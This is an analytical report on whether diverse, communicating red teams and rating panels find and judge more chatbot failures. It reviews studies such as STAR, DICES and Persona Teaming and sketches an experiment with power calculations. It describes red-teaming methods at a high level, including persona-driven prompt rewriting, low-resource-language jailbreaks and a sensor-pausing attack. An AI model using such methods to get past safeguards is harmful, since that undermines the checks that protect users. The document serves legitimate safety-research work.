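A safety panel needs a lone minority member mainly for what the others don't know, and discussion tends to leave that out. If only one member in five knows that "ceca" is a slur, the other four may not hear about it before they vote. In this example, a second member who knows would raise the chance that they hear about it from 0.30 to 0.51. This is an argument for having at least two people from a group, and it holds even if no one is biased or feels like a token.

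The comparison may be too pessimistic. The students couldn't tell which of their facts were unique, whereas a Singaporean who sees "ceca" in a reply probably realises that her colleagues have missed it. This awareness seems to help if the whole group has it. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) found that groups discussed more of the unshared information when they had been told publicly who was the expert on what. An organiser can also avoid the problem by having everyone write down a verdict and a reason before the discussion starts, so that each finding is recorded even if nobody raises it in conversation.

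### After the find

A tester who reports a failure still has to convince the person who checks reports, who may not believe it, may rank it below others, or may accept it and leave it unfixed. Game reviewers mostly overlooked games made by teams with more women, and Bas Hofstra and colleagues found a similar pattern in science.

In *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science* (2020), Hofstra and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015. They counted a thesis as novel when it linked two scientific concepts for the first time, and measured uptake by how often later theses used the new link. Students whose gender or race was under-represented in their field introduced more new links, but later authors used those links less. Even when their contributions were equally influential, these students were less likely to have successful academic careers.

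A thesis is mostly one person's work, so these results fairly clearly separate producing ideas from having others use them. Under-represented students produced original ideas without needing a team, but other researchers took up those ideas less often. Prejudice could explain this, but the students' links also tended to join ideas that were further apart, and researchers may find such links harder to use whoever proposes them. The study inferred identity from names and other records, and it compared different ideas rather than the same idea under different names.

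The same kind of loss could cancel the benefit of diversity in a red team. In the Singlish and Pidgin example, the mixed team found 55.8 failures without talking, and the uniform team of four Singaporeans found 47.3. Suppose checkers accept every true report from a Singaporean but only half of those from a Nigerian. The mixed team would then have about 44 confirmed failures, fewer than the uniform team. It would have more only if checkers accepted more than about 63% of the Nigerians' true reports. Since a novel failure has to be confirmed, b1 could be zero or negative even though diverse testers who never talk find more failures.

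Integration might help here, because a colleague who trusts the Nigerian tester can explain or vouch for her report. But a red team's finding is easier to check than a scientific idea, because the checker can usually run the prompt again. That is enough to confirm a leak of private data, but to confirm an insult in Pidgin, the checker must also understand the words or ask someone who does. *STAR* brings in a third rater when two disagree, which is one way to build such consultation into the process.

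### What testers say happens to their reports

There is little direct evidence on how companies treat the findings. In 2024, Zhang, Milton and colleagues wrote in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that few researchers, if any, had studied red teaming itself, and that non-disclosure agreements often hid the work. Ren and colleagues have since interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Some tested for technology companies or outside contractors, and five were university researchers. The interviewees' average age was 26, more than half had less than a year's experience, and only two were women.

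Much of the resistance they described concerned timing. Companies often brought in red teams after the software was finished, and sometimes just before release, when any serious finding meant expensive changes. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win. Another tester and some colleagues tested an AI weather-prediction system and managed to pause the sensors that fed it. Managers at first enjoyed the team's invented disaster reports and considered using them for publicity, but later ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not repair the flaw, which was part of the system's design.

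Disbelief does not seem to have been the problem in either case, and the second team had shown that its attack worked. Closer ties among the testers would probably have changed little, because the people they needed to persuade were managers and developers. A red team could be well integrated internally and still have no standing in the company.

Closer ties to developers can also narrow the search. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for bugs in that training and become less creative. The copying experiments show a similar pattern among testers. But developers must also fix the failures that testers find. Testers could work apart from developers during the search and closely with them afterwards, though Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams throughout development, so that developers learn of failures while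 they can still change the design.

Narrow instructions can limit what counts as a finding. An outside expert working on a government chatbot described receiving a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and writing prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. On a social media company's team, four people each monitored their own share of a keyword list, and their discussions didn't go beyond it. Under rules like these, a tester who knows an unlisted slur has no reason to use that knowledge, however well she gets on with her colleagues.

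Testers often had little authority. In one project six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues conclude that junior testers met more resistance to their findings, and that women noticed fairness problems which male colleagues sometimes dismissed. The first conclusion is plausible, but almost everyone they interviewed was young, so there were few senior testers for comparison. The second has little support, because the article cites only one woman and one man for it, and elsewhere uses the man's remark to illustrate how others dismissed male testers' concerns. Ren and colleagues didn't count how many reports from women and men, or from juniors and seniors, led to a fix.

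## Does a tester's identity change which AI failures are found or how they are judged?

When testers work separately, diversity helps only if their backgrounds change which failures they tend to find. *STAR*, a Google DeepMind paper, compared people who attacked a chatbot about their own demographic group with outsiders who attacked it about that group. The members were no more successful than the outsiders. However, members of the targeted group judged the chatbot's replies more severely than outsiders did. Identity therefore seems to have affected how failures were judged more than whether testers found them.

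### Attacking a chatbot about one's own group

In January 2024, 225 US residents, working separately, tried to make a chatbot break its content rules in 8,360 conversations, about 37 each. For each conversation, a program wrote instructions that set the rule to break, how hard to push and the kind of use to imitate, such as looking something up. Testers chose the topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group, defined by race, gender or both. The researchers planned for half of the attacks on each group to come from its members and half from outsiders.

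| Outcome of the attack | Members of the group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Chatbot broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

The table labels the second row only "Both", but its caption suggests that the row counts breaks of any rule. Neither difference is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the first row, calculated from the p-value, runs from about 9 percentage points in the outsiders' favour to about 3 in the members' favour. A large advantage for members is therefore unlikely in this task, although the true interval is wider if the test did not account for each tester holding dozens of conversations.

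The second row might mean that members came across more failures they had not been assigned to look for. Only the testers, not the later raters, were asked about rules other than the assigned one, so the figure may depend on the members' own judgement, which could be stricter.

Members and outsiders can succeed equally often and still find different failures. In the earlier Singlish and Pidgin example, the two kinds of tester were equally successful, and mixing them helped because their finds overlapped so little. *STAR* counted how often attacks worked, but did not count how many distinct failures the members found that the outsiders missed. An attack that drew out a familiar stereotype counted as much as one that drew out a stereotype nobody had recorded.

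The instructions also supplied some of what a tester's identity might otherwise contribute, because they told everyone which group to target. A tester from an overlooked group may be valuable mainly because she thinks of testing how the chatbot treats that group. The groups were also broad American categories, and most Americans know the common stereotypes about them. Outsiders would have been at a greater disadvantage if the task had required knowing a word like "ceca".

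*STAR* also suggests that instructions can strongly influence what testers look for. The researchers sorted thousands of conversations from their own study, Anthropic's crowd and DEF CON into 20 themes. Three themes that their instructions covered (bias about gender or race, racism, and medicine) made up 56% of *STAR*'s conversations. The largest themes at DEF CON included passwords and financial data, which fits an event where one task was to extract a credit card number. Anthropic's crowd, who had much more freedom, most often asked for help with malicious acts. The three exercises also used different people and models, so instructions are only part of the explanation.

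Regardless of who was testing, the chatbot was also more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than its separate results for race and gender would predict. The researchers could see this because the program assigned targets to spread the attacks fairly evenly across combinations of race and gender, which testers choosing their own targets might not have done.

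### Members were stricter judges

After each attack, two raters read the conversation and chose one of four answers, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't". There were 286 raters, many of whom also worked as testers, though nobody saw the same conversation twice. If an attack targeted a group, the researchers normally gave the conversation to raters from that group, but they gave some to outsiders for comparison. The next table shows how often each kind of rater thought the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule.

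| Rule | Members of the group | Outsiders | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | Yes |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | No |
| Both together | 45% | 39% | Yes |

The article's text gives the combined figures as 45% and 30%, which conflicts with its table. The outsiders' rate was 41% for each rule, so their combined rate should also be 41%. The table is more credible because its figure of 39% is much closer to that than 30% is. The remaining difference may be a small error, or the researchers may have left out some conversations without saying so.

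Taken at face value, the hate speech result means that members would record 50 failures in a set of 100 conversations where outsiders would record 41. An organiser could therefore raise the count by about a fifth by replacing outsiders with members as raters, without finding any new failures.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, members and outsiders mostly read different conversations. Members alone rated 59% of them, outsiders alone rated 24%, and both rated only 17%. Second, the instructions may have affected the ratings. Raters read that people who belong to a group are best placed to judge harm to it, and that they themselves seemed best suited to judge from the perspective of particular groups. Reading this may make someone look harder for offence than they otherwise would. An experiment could avoid both problems by giving members and outsiders identical conversations and neutral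 instructions.

The raters' written explanations suggest that members and outsiders also noticed different things. Members more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when a user said something offensive and the chatbot didn't disagree. They were also more likely to mention a refusal or disclaimer when they judged that the chatbot had followed the rule. A panel with both kinds of rater might therefore catch problems that one kind alone would miss, provided that the method for reaching a verdict doesn't discard objections raised by a minority of the panel.

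### Passing on reasons in writing

*STAR* has a procedure for such objections. Raters explain their answers in a few sentences. If two raters' scores differ by at least two steps on the four-point scale, a third person, the arbitrator, reads the conversation and both explanations, then gives their own rating and reasons. The researchers keep all three ratings. They choose the arbitrator by the same rule as the raters, so a conversation about a group normally goes to another member of that group.

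The raters give the arbitrator their reasons but hear nothing back, not even the outcome, so they can't answer an objection or change their minds. But they also don't have to interrupt a colleague or speak up in a meeting, so a quiet rater's reasons reach the arbitrator as reliably as a talkative one's.

Arbitrators usually weighed both raters' explanations and partly agreed with each. In one case, a rater had complained that a chatbot's list of controversial women contained only conservatives. The arbitrator saw the point but mostly agreed with the other rater, because the user had asked for controversial people and the list's political slant seemed like a coincidence. Some disagreements were about how to interpret the instructions, such as whether a story containing stereotypes "promotes" them. No arbitrators worked without the explanations, so the study can't show that reading them improved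 the verdicts.

Arbitration also depends on who the raters are, because it begins only when they disagree. Suppose one rater in five knows that "ceca" is a slur, and the organiser picks two raters at random. With probability 0.64, both will miss it and no arbitrator will see the conversation. With probability 0.32, exactly one of them will know the word and can explain it to the arbitrator. Matching solves most of this problem by sending the conversation to people who are likely to know the word, and the exchange of reasons helps in the remaining cases.

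### How a panel's make-up can change its verdict

A panel without arbitration often takes a majority vote. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, published unusually detailed data on how different raters would vote. In all the conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. One part of the dataset supplied the rating task in *SimBench*. In the other part, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, and the researchers kept the ratings of the 104 who seemed to have worked carefully.

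In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Christopher Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) describe how these 104 people judged a short exchange in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters.

If five people vote independently at those rates, the chance that a majority calls the reply unsafe depends heavily on who they are.

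| Panel of five | Chance of an "unsafe" verdict |
|---|---|
| Five white raters | 25% |
| Four white, one Black | 36% |
| Three white, two Black | 49% |
| Five Black raters | 84% |

The panel's composition makes a large difference here, even though its members don't talk to each other. But a single Black member raises the chance of catching the failure by only 11 percentage points, because the others can outvote her. To catch the failure in a conversation like this one, an organiser would do better to send it to several Black raters, as *STAR* does, than to spread them thinly across every panel.

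Homan and colleagues chose this exchange to illustrate disagreement, so most conversations probably divide people less. A diverse crowd also isn't necessarily strict. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority verdict with an in-house safety expert's on 350 conversations, and the two differed on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. The expert may have been too strict, or may have known the company's rules better. Either way, an organiser who replaced the expert with the crowd's majority vote would have recorded fewer failures.

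### Group differences and individual ones

Across the whole dataset, Christopher Homan and colleagues found no clear differences by race alone or gender alone. Combinations of the two mattered more. For example, South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Age seemed to have a strong effect, but their article is inconsistent about the direction. In the main results, older raters are less likely to answer "safe", while in the discussion, younger raters are more likely to answer "unsafe".

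A statistical model based only on the rater and the conversation explained 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. The first model gave each rater a personal baseline, which already captures any tendency of, say, South Asian women to be stricter and leaves the demographic variables little to add. The small increase therefore doesn't measure the full contribution of demographics.

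Without the personal baselines, the same variables explain 28% to 30%, but this overstates the role of demographics because the variables include the phase of data collection. Phase produced the largest differences, and the last phase had a larger share of harmful conversations by design. The published figures therefore don't show how much demographics alone explain. The models also allow the effect of race to vary with a conversation's severity but not its subject. If Black raters are stricter about lynching but no stricter in general, the models would miss much of what happened with the lynching exchange.

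Later studies mostly agree that someone's demographic group only weakly predicts how they will rate an average item. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four English datasets in which people judged whether online comments were hateful, toxic or offensive. They looked at the raters' characteristics, the wording of the comments and the interactions between them. In two of the datasets, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself. But the older the raters were, the more their judgements depended on whether a comment contained hateful words, and in a third dataset women seemed to give higher toxicity ratings to comments with slurs related to prostitution.

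Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so "no clear effect" doesn't mean none. Results depend a good deal on the choice of method. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a weak demographic signal in the DICES data, probably because harm is complicated to judge, but a strong one in a large collection of toxic comments, especially for age. Maurer and colleagues analysed about 16% of the same collection and found that the only rater characteristics with clear effects by themselves in all three of their samples were attitudes to the particular comment, such as whether the site should remove it.

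The two results are compatible, since age may predict ratings when it is a model's only predictor but not once the model includes the rater's opinion of the comment. The second finding is less informative than it looks, because someone who wants a comment removed will almost always call it toxic. When recruiting a panel, an organiser can ask applicants their age but not their opinion of comments the chatbot hasn't yet written.

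Organisers could ask about general values instead. In the third dataset, Maurer and colleagues split the raters into two groups with similar demographics. Only one personal trait, how much the rater cared about protecting vulnerable people, had a clear effect on its own in both groups. Only about half of the effects found in one group appeared in the other, which suggests that much of the disagreement is between individuals with similar demographics. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier research in which moral values or a rater's own habits predicted safety ratings better than demographics did. It adds that demographics are a useful substitute because data on values is expensive to collect, and that culture matters even in safety datasets whose creators weren't looking for cultural disagreement.

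People can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared the rules that seemed to guide different groups' ratings. For some pairs of groups, a rule unique to one group often led to a verdict that the other group reached by a different rule. If one rater rejects a joke because it is cruel and another because it is racist, the second rater adds a reason for rejecting it but doesn't find another failure.

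The wording of the question affects ratings too. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), raters judged separately whether an AI-generated image would harm them and whether it would harm others. They agreed more about harm to others than about harm to themselves, and the gap between a rater's two answers varied by demographic group. Raters asked only "Is this harmful?" must each decide whose harm to consider, and differences in that choice may be recorded as disagreement about the image.

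These results support choosing a safety panel's raters to suit each item rather than to fill a quota. Maurer and colleagues suggest having many women of different backgrounds judge comments with slurs aimed at women, while other comments may need no special panel. Someone must recognise what a comment is about before assigning it, which is easy with a well-known slur but hard with "ceca".

### Choosing what to look for

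People who test a chatbot without an assigned target have more opportunity to use what they know. Studies of user-led auditing, in which ordinary users look for harmful behaviour in the systems they use, examine this freer kind of search. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites several such studies for the view that testers' identities and backgrounds shape their strategies, and so the risks they are likely to uncover. One is a 2021 study by Shen and colleagues of how everyday users bring harmful behaviour in algorithms to light. *Persona Teaming* also cites a 2022 study by DeVos and colleagues of users' search strategies, but for the narrower point that ordinary users often phrase their prompts as stories or conversation.

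Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, observed how people draw on their own lives when searching for AI failures. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, whom many Koreans regard as less able than graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. Each participant had 45 minutes to make a chatbot express this prejudice. The researchers set the stereotype but let participants decide which situations to explore.

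Many participants based their tests on something that had happened to them or that they feared. One had worked as a private tutor and heard that parents in the area wanted tutors from prestigious universities, so he tested how the chatbot would portray such a parent. A tester without that experience might never think to ask about tutoring.

The participants in the Korean study made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures. They thought outsiders could not have asked such searching questions, but no outsiders took part, so the study can't show whether they were right. *STAR* compared group members with outsiders and found no advantage for members, although its testers had more detailed instructions. The Korean success rate also depends on the participants' own judgement. Those who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes (a correlation of 0.49),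 which could mean that they searched better or that they counted more replies as biased.

Participants' distress rose sharply during the session, and they came away believing that others valued their group less, though their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants because of their reactions. Asking people to attack a chatbot about their own group therefore demands more of them than of other testers. If members are no better at making these attacks than outsiders, as *STAR* suggests for broad groups, there is a case for having outsiders make the attacks and asking members to judge a smaller number of replies.

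Some participants wanted to see each other's successful prompts, which they thought would be more useful than the general examples in their instructions. Sharing those prompts might have helped people who were stuck, but it could also have led 20 people with different memories to focus on the same few situations.

### Language and region

Language should matter more than any other difference between testers, because it limits what they can do. Someone who doesn't know Tamil can't easily hold a conversation in it or tell whether a reply is insulting. A translation program can help, but it may turn a slur into a harmless word. *STAR* could not measure the effect of language, because all its participants lived in the United States and attacked the model only in English. Its finding about race and gender therefore can't be extended to nationality or language.

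*STAR* notes that most red teaming focuses on English and so leaves out many groups and their languages. It cites *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, a 2024 paper by Yong, Menghini and Bach. As its title suggests, safeguards that work in English may fail in languages for which developers have little text. This supports recruiting speakers of those languages, whatever their gender or ethnicity.

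Singapore's challenge, which brought together specialists from nine countries, is more relevant to an organiser. Its accepted reports show that such a group can find many failures, but not how many of them a team from one country would have missed. Measuring that would require having people from several countries test the same model in the same languages, then counting the failures that only one nationality found.

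### Models in borrowed identities

Recruiting testers from many backgrounds is slow and expensive, so Deng and colleagues tried giving identities to a language model instead. They started with an existing program that repeatedly rewrites test prompts to make them more effective. They added personas, short descriptions of imaginary people that tell the model whose point of view to adopt. Some personas were experts in a kind of manipulation, and others were ordinary users described by traits such as age, ethnicity, religion and politics. The researchers wrote four personas by hand and had the model generate others to suit each prompt.

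Each condition produced about 2,000 prompts. Higher scores in the last column mean more variety, measured by how rarely prompts repeat each other's words.

| Method | Success rate | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Existing program, no persona | 11% | 0.61 |
| Program plus political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| Program plus historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| Program plus stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
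| Program plus yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| Program plus generated experts | 23% | 0.62 |
| Program plus generated ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 |
| Generated experts only | 16% | 0.63 |
| Generated ordinary users only | 8% | 0.66 |

Every persona raised the success rate when Deng and colleagues added it to the program, but the generated ordinary users did worse than the program when used in its place. The article's text does not mention another exception. With the yoga instructor, 40% of rounds had at least one success, compared with 44% for the program without a persona.

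Expert personas succeeded more often, while ordinary-user personas tended to produce more varied prompts. All four handwritten personas reduced the variety of wording, as one would expect if a single character keeps returning to the same concerns. Generating a new persona for each prompt, the automated equivalent of recruiting many different people, avoided this. It gave the highest variety in the table when the personas were ordinary users.

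Attacks can be worded differently and still use the same method, so the historical revisionist's 28% success rate could come from hundreds of versions of one trick. The personas also differed from each other in many ways at once, so the results can't show what changing only a persona's gender or ethnicity would do. The success rates of the two handwritten experts were ten percentage points apart, a bigger gap than the one between either ordinary user and no persona.

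Deng and colleagues say that their personas can be fairly stereotypical and are far from capturing real people's expertise and experience. The Korean tutor based his test on a conversation he remembered, but a model playing a Korean tutor can only draw on what people have written about tutors, so it will tend to produce the worries people expect a Korean tutor to have.

GPT-4o wrote the prompts, answered them and judged whether the answers were unsafe, so gaps in its knowledge would affect all three steps. If it didn't know that "ceca" is a slur, a Singaporean persona would not help it write a prompt about the word. And if the word appeared in an answer by chance, the model would probably judge the answer safe.

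## How could the claim be tested on AI red teams?

No study published by early December 2026 seems to have varied both who is on an AI red team and whether its members communicate. An experiment with four kinds of team could do this, but it would need strict rules for counting failures and far more teams than most team experiments have.

### The closest existing studies

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 exercises with human testers. They list 14 in which people worked individually and five in which they worked in teams. No exercise is on both lists, but one of the 19 on neither list may have used both arrangements. Comparing the individual and team exercises wouldn't establish whether the claim is true, because they also differed in the model, the task and the pay. The review sorts testers by expertise but not by demographics.

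Other research on auditing and bug hunting covers only part of the comparison. *STAR* compared members of a targeted group with outsiders, but all its testers worked alone. Kim and colleagues' study included neither outsiders nor teams. Maillart and colleagues counted bug hunters without recording their demographics or their contact with each other.

Studies of crowd auditing have similar gaps. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) observes how everyday users share the work of an audit but doesn't assign them to teams. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, recorded the demographics of 500 Americans who judged which cases of AI bias most deserved review. Each person judged alone, and the researchers had already used a language model to find the cases.

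The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a red team's composition, but not communication between its members, among the factors that can significantly influence the team's results.

### Four kinds of team

Suppose researchers recruit equal numbers of Singaporeans and Nigerians to test a chatbot in teams of four.

| | Isolated | Connected |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Four people from one country work alone | Four people from one country share a chat channel |
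| Diverse | Two Singaporeans and two Nigerians work alone | Two Singaporeans and two Nigerians share a chat channel |

Half of the uniform teams are Singaporean and half are Nigerian, so each of the four conditions contains the same mix of people overall. If all the uniform teams were Singaporean, the result would depend partly on which country had the better testers. The researchers would also give everyone a short skills test, form teams with similar total scores, and then randomly choose which teams to connect.

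In the isolated conditions, each team is a nominal group with as much working time as a connected team. The researchers should assign people to groups before testing starts, so that nobody can later choose combinations that give a favorable result.

Researchers can easily control a shared chat channel. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on generative AI and team creativity at a Chinese university, students sat at partitioned workstations and communicated with teammates only through the experiment's own chat. The same set-up would let researchers read what red-teamers told each other, but it would test only one form of integration, talking during the task. To test the effect of past joint work, researchers could have some teams complete a practice project together a week earlier. A questionnaire could measure whether members felt that colleagues listened to them.

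The four conditions also leave out cases where a majority talk among themselves and ignore the minority. To study that, researchers could give each mixed team two private two-person channels. In some teams, each channel would connect people from the same country, and in others, it would connect a Singaporean with a Nigerian. Everyone would then have one contact, and the teams would differ only in whether that contact was from the other country.

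The teams being compared have to be equal in every other respect. The question bank in Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey is a useful checklist because it covers time, computing power, access to the model, automated tools, incentives and instructions. Tools are especially important to control because an AI assistant that knows Nigerian Pidgin would make a Singaporean tester more like a Nigerian one. Researchers could ban such assistants or give everyone the same one.

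Instructions can change the results even when the tester stays the same. Feffer, Qian and colleagues had a language model carry out 22,500 attacks under 45 sets of instructions adapted from real exercises. About 22% of the attacks succeeded when the instructions included examples and 14% when they didn't, although the instructions also differed in other ways. All four kinds of team should therefore get the same instructions. These should also leave testers free to choose their targets, because telling everyone to look for Singlish slurs would remove much of the advantage of having a Singaporean on the team.

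### Counting novel failures

Before testing begins, the researchers need a reference list of known failures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures novelty against a curated set of starting prompts, patterns from public benchmarks and known families of attack. For a red-team experiment, researchers could add the developer's own records. With hundreds of teams, using one fixed list is better than excluding whatever other teams found, because excluding those findings would make each team's score depend on the other teams.

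A chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time, so whoever confirms a report should run the prompt several times and apply a rule set in advance, such as counting a failure only if it appears in at least two of ten runs.

Merging duplicates can change the totals considerably. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) reports that 30% to 40% of submissions to bug bounty programmes are duplicates. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests three possible criteria for counting a failure as new: it falls into a category nobody has seen yet, existing fixes don't cover it, or it is far enough from earlier failures in an embedding space.

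An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings. Measuring the distance between two embeddings is quick and takes little computing, but a large distance can reflect odd wording rather than a different meaning. The example below uses invented distances. Its reference list includes a typed request that made the chatbot call someone a "ceca", a word the developer has since blocked in typed text.

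| New report | Distance from the known prompt | Does the existing fix cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same request, typed as a pirate song | 0.55 | Yes |
| The same request, with "ceca" moved into a picture | 0.05 | No |

If researchers count every prompt with a distance above 0.3 as novel, they will accept the pirate song and reject the picture. They would be wrong both times, because only the picture exposes a weakness the developer still has to fix.

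This error could also bias the comparison between teams. People from different countries may phrase the same attack differently, while colleagues who share a channel may pick up each other's phrases. A score based on wording would then be higher for diverse, isolated teams even if every team found the same failures.

Li and colleagues reduced the problem by embedding descriptions of failures instead of prompts. They used a language model to describe what had gone wrong in records of coding agents' work, then grouped the descriptions into 538 categories. The pirate song and the plain request would probably get similar descriptions. But a model that can't interpret "ceca" might not describe a failure, so people still need to check the results.

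Researchers can also weight each failure by its severity, but the choice of weights may decide which team scores higher. If one team finds 12 minor failures and another finds four minor ones and a severe one, the second team wins 14 to 12 when a severe failure counts ten times as much as a minor one, but loses 12 to 9 when it counts five times as much. Researchers should fix the weights in advance and publish the unweighted counts as well.

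The same mixed panel should judge the reports from all four conditions, in random order and without knowing which team sent them. The panel may be able to tell from a report about Singlish that its writer is Singaporean, but not whether the writer's team was mixed or connected.

The panel also needs a clear question. In one of Alexander and colleagues' cases, AI characters described as women were more likely than those described as men to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger approached. One participant objected that this made women seem too fearful, while another found it realistic. A panel that asks whether a reply seems realistic may let familiar stereotypes pass, so it should ask whether the reply breaks the rule.

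### Estimating the failures nobody has found

A count of failures doesn't show how many remain. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count species in a forest, and one of their solutions is the Chao1 estimate:

Estimated total = S + f1² / (2·f2)

S is the number of different failures found, f1 the number found exactly once, and f2 the number found exactly twice. If many failures were found only once, there are probably many more that nobody has found.

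Suppose a team makes 75 confirmed finds of 40 different failures. Testers found 18 of the failures once, nine twice and 13 three times. The estimated total is 40 + 18²/(2 × 9) = 58, so about 18 failures remain and the team has found 69% of the total.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to a program that searches for bugs by feeding random variations of a file into other software. After 12 hours it had found 4,944 different paths through the software, 447 of them once and 70 twice. That gives an estimated total of 6,371 paths, of which the program had found 77.6%. After a week, it had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the first estimate was probably about 18% too high. Böhme warns that such programs don't sample at random, because they use past results to choose what to try next.

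Human testers do the same, and connected testers also respond to each other's results. Suppose the team of four shares its findings, and colleagues repeat nine of the failures that only one person would otherwise have found. Now f1 is 9 and f2 is 18, so the estimated total is 40 + 81/36, or about 42. The team has found the same 40 failures, but its coverage appears to be 95% instead of 69%. If the members instead divided the work to avoid repeating each other, f2 would shrink and the estimate could become far too high.

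Like Nielsen and Landauer's estimate, Chao1 depends on who the testers are, even if they never communicate. In the Singlish and Pidgin example, the true number of failures is 100, but the expected counts give an estimate of about 78 for four isolated Singaporeans and 130 for the mixed team. Researchers therefore shouldn't use Chao1 to decide which kind of team did better. They could use it to estimate the total across the whole experiment, counting each failure once for every team that found it, since the teams don't communicate with each other. Differences between the teams could still bias that estimate.

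### What "only when" requires

To support the claim, an experiment has to show that diversity has almost no effect in isolated teams and helps more in connected ones.

Suppose isolated diverse teams find an average of 0.5 more failures than isolated uniform teams, with a 90% confidence interval from −1 to 2. The true difference could be zero or nearly two failures. To check whether the difference is negligible, researchers can use an equivalence test, for which they state in advance the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. If they choose one failure, the whole interval has to lie between −1 and 1. Here it extends to 2, so the test doesn't show that the teams are equivalent. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

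Researchers estimate the interaction by subtracting the effect of diversity in isolated teams from its effect in connected teams. The result, d, is measured in standard deviations of the teams' scores. With n teams in each condition, each condition's average has a variance of 1/n. Calculating d involves adding and subtracting four averages, so its variance is 4/n and its standard error is 2/√n.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the usual 5% level, the true value has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. Setting d equal to 2.8 × 2/√n and solving for n gives:

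n = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

| Interaction (d) | Teams per condition | Teams in all | People in teams of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 126 | 504 | 2,016 |
| 0.25 | 502 | 2,008 | 8,032 |
| 0.1 | 3,136 | 12,544 | 50,176 |

If the standard deviation is four failures, an interaction of 0.5 means that diversity adds two more failures in connected teams than in isolated ones. That would be a large effect. In the video-game study, the interaction was about 0.05 for each standard deviation of diversity and inclusion. If an experiment changed both by two standard deviations, the equivalent d would be about 0.2, and detecting it would take 784 teams per condition.

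*Too Late to Prune* recruited 450 students for 150 teams, with 30 teams in each of five conditions. This gave the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations between two conditions. With four conditions of that size, they would have the same chance of detecting an interaction of about 1.0 standard deviation.

The equivalence test may need even more teams. If diversity has no effect in isolated teams, an 80% chance of passing requires about 17.1/m² teams in each isolated condition, where m is the largest difference, in standard deviations, that researchers would ignore. If m is 0.25, or one failure, that is about 275 teams. With 126 teams per condition, m would have to be about 0.37, or one and a half failures, which is hard to call negligible when the experiment is designed to detect an interaction of two failures. The chance of passing both tests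 is also lower than the chance of passing either one.

Researchers can reduce the number of teams they need by adjusting for scores on the skills test. If those scores have a correlation of 0.6 with teams' results, detecting an interaction of 0.5 takes 81 teams per condition instead of 126.

Even fewer teams are needed if each one is used twice. Each team's members could test one chatbot in isolation and then a different one with a shared channel. If teams' scores in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.5, 63 uniform and 63 diverse teams are enough. The isolated round has to come first, because testers can't forget what their colleagues have taught them. Practice would improve scores in the second round, but it wouldn't affect the interaction if uniform and diverse teams improved equally.

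### Other explanations for a difference

Language is the hardest confound to remove. A team of Singaporeans and Nigerians can test a chatbot in more dialects than a team of one nationality, so it may find more failures because of the languages its members speak. Such a result would still help an organiser who wants to recruit by nationality, but it wouldn't support recruiting by gender. To separate the effects of gender and language, researchers could run the experiment with women and men who all speak the same languages. Language can also reduce the benefit of a shared channel if some members have to write to colleagues in a language they know less well.

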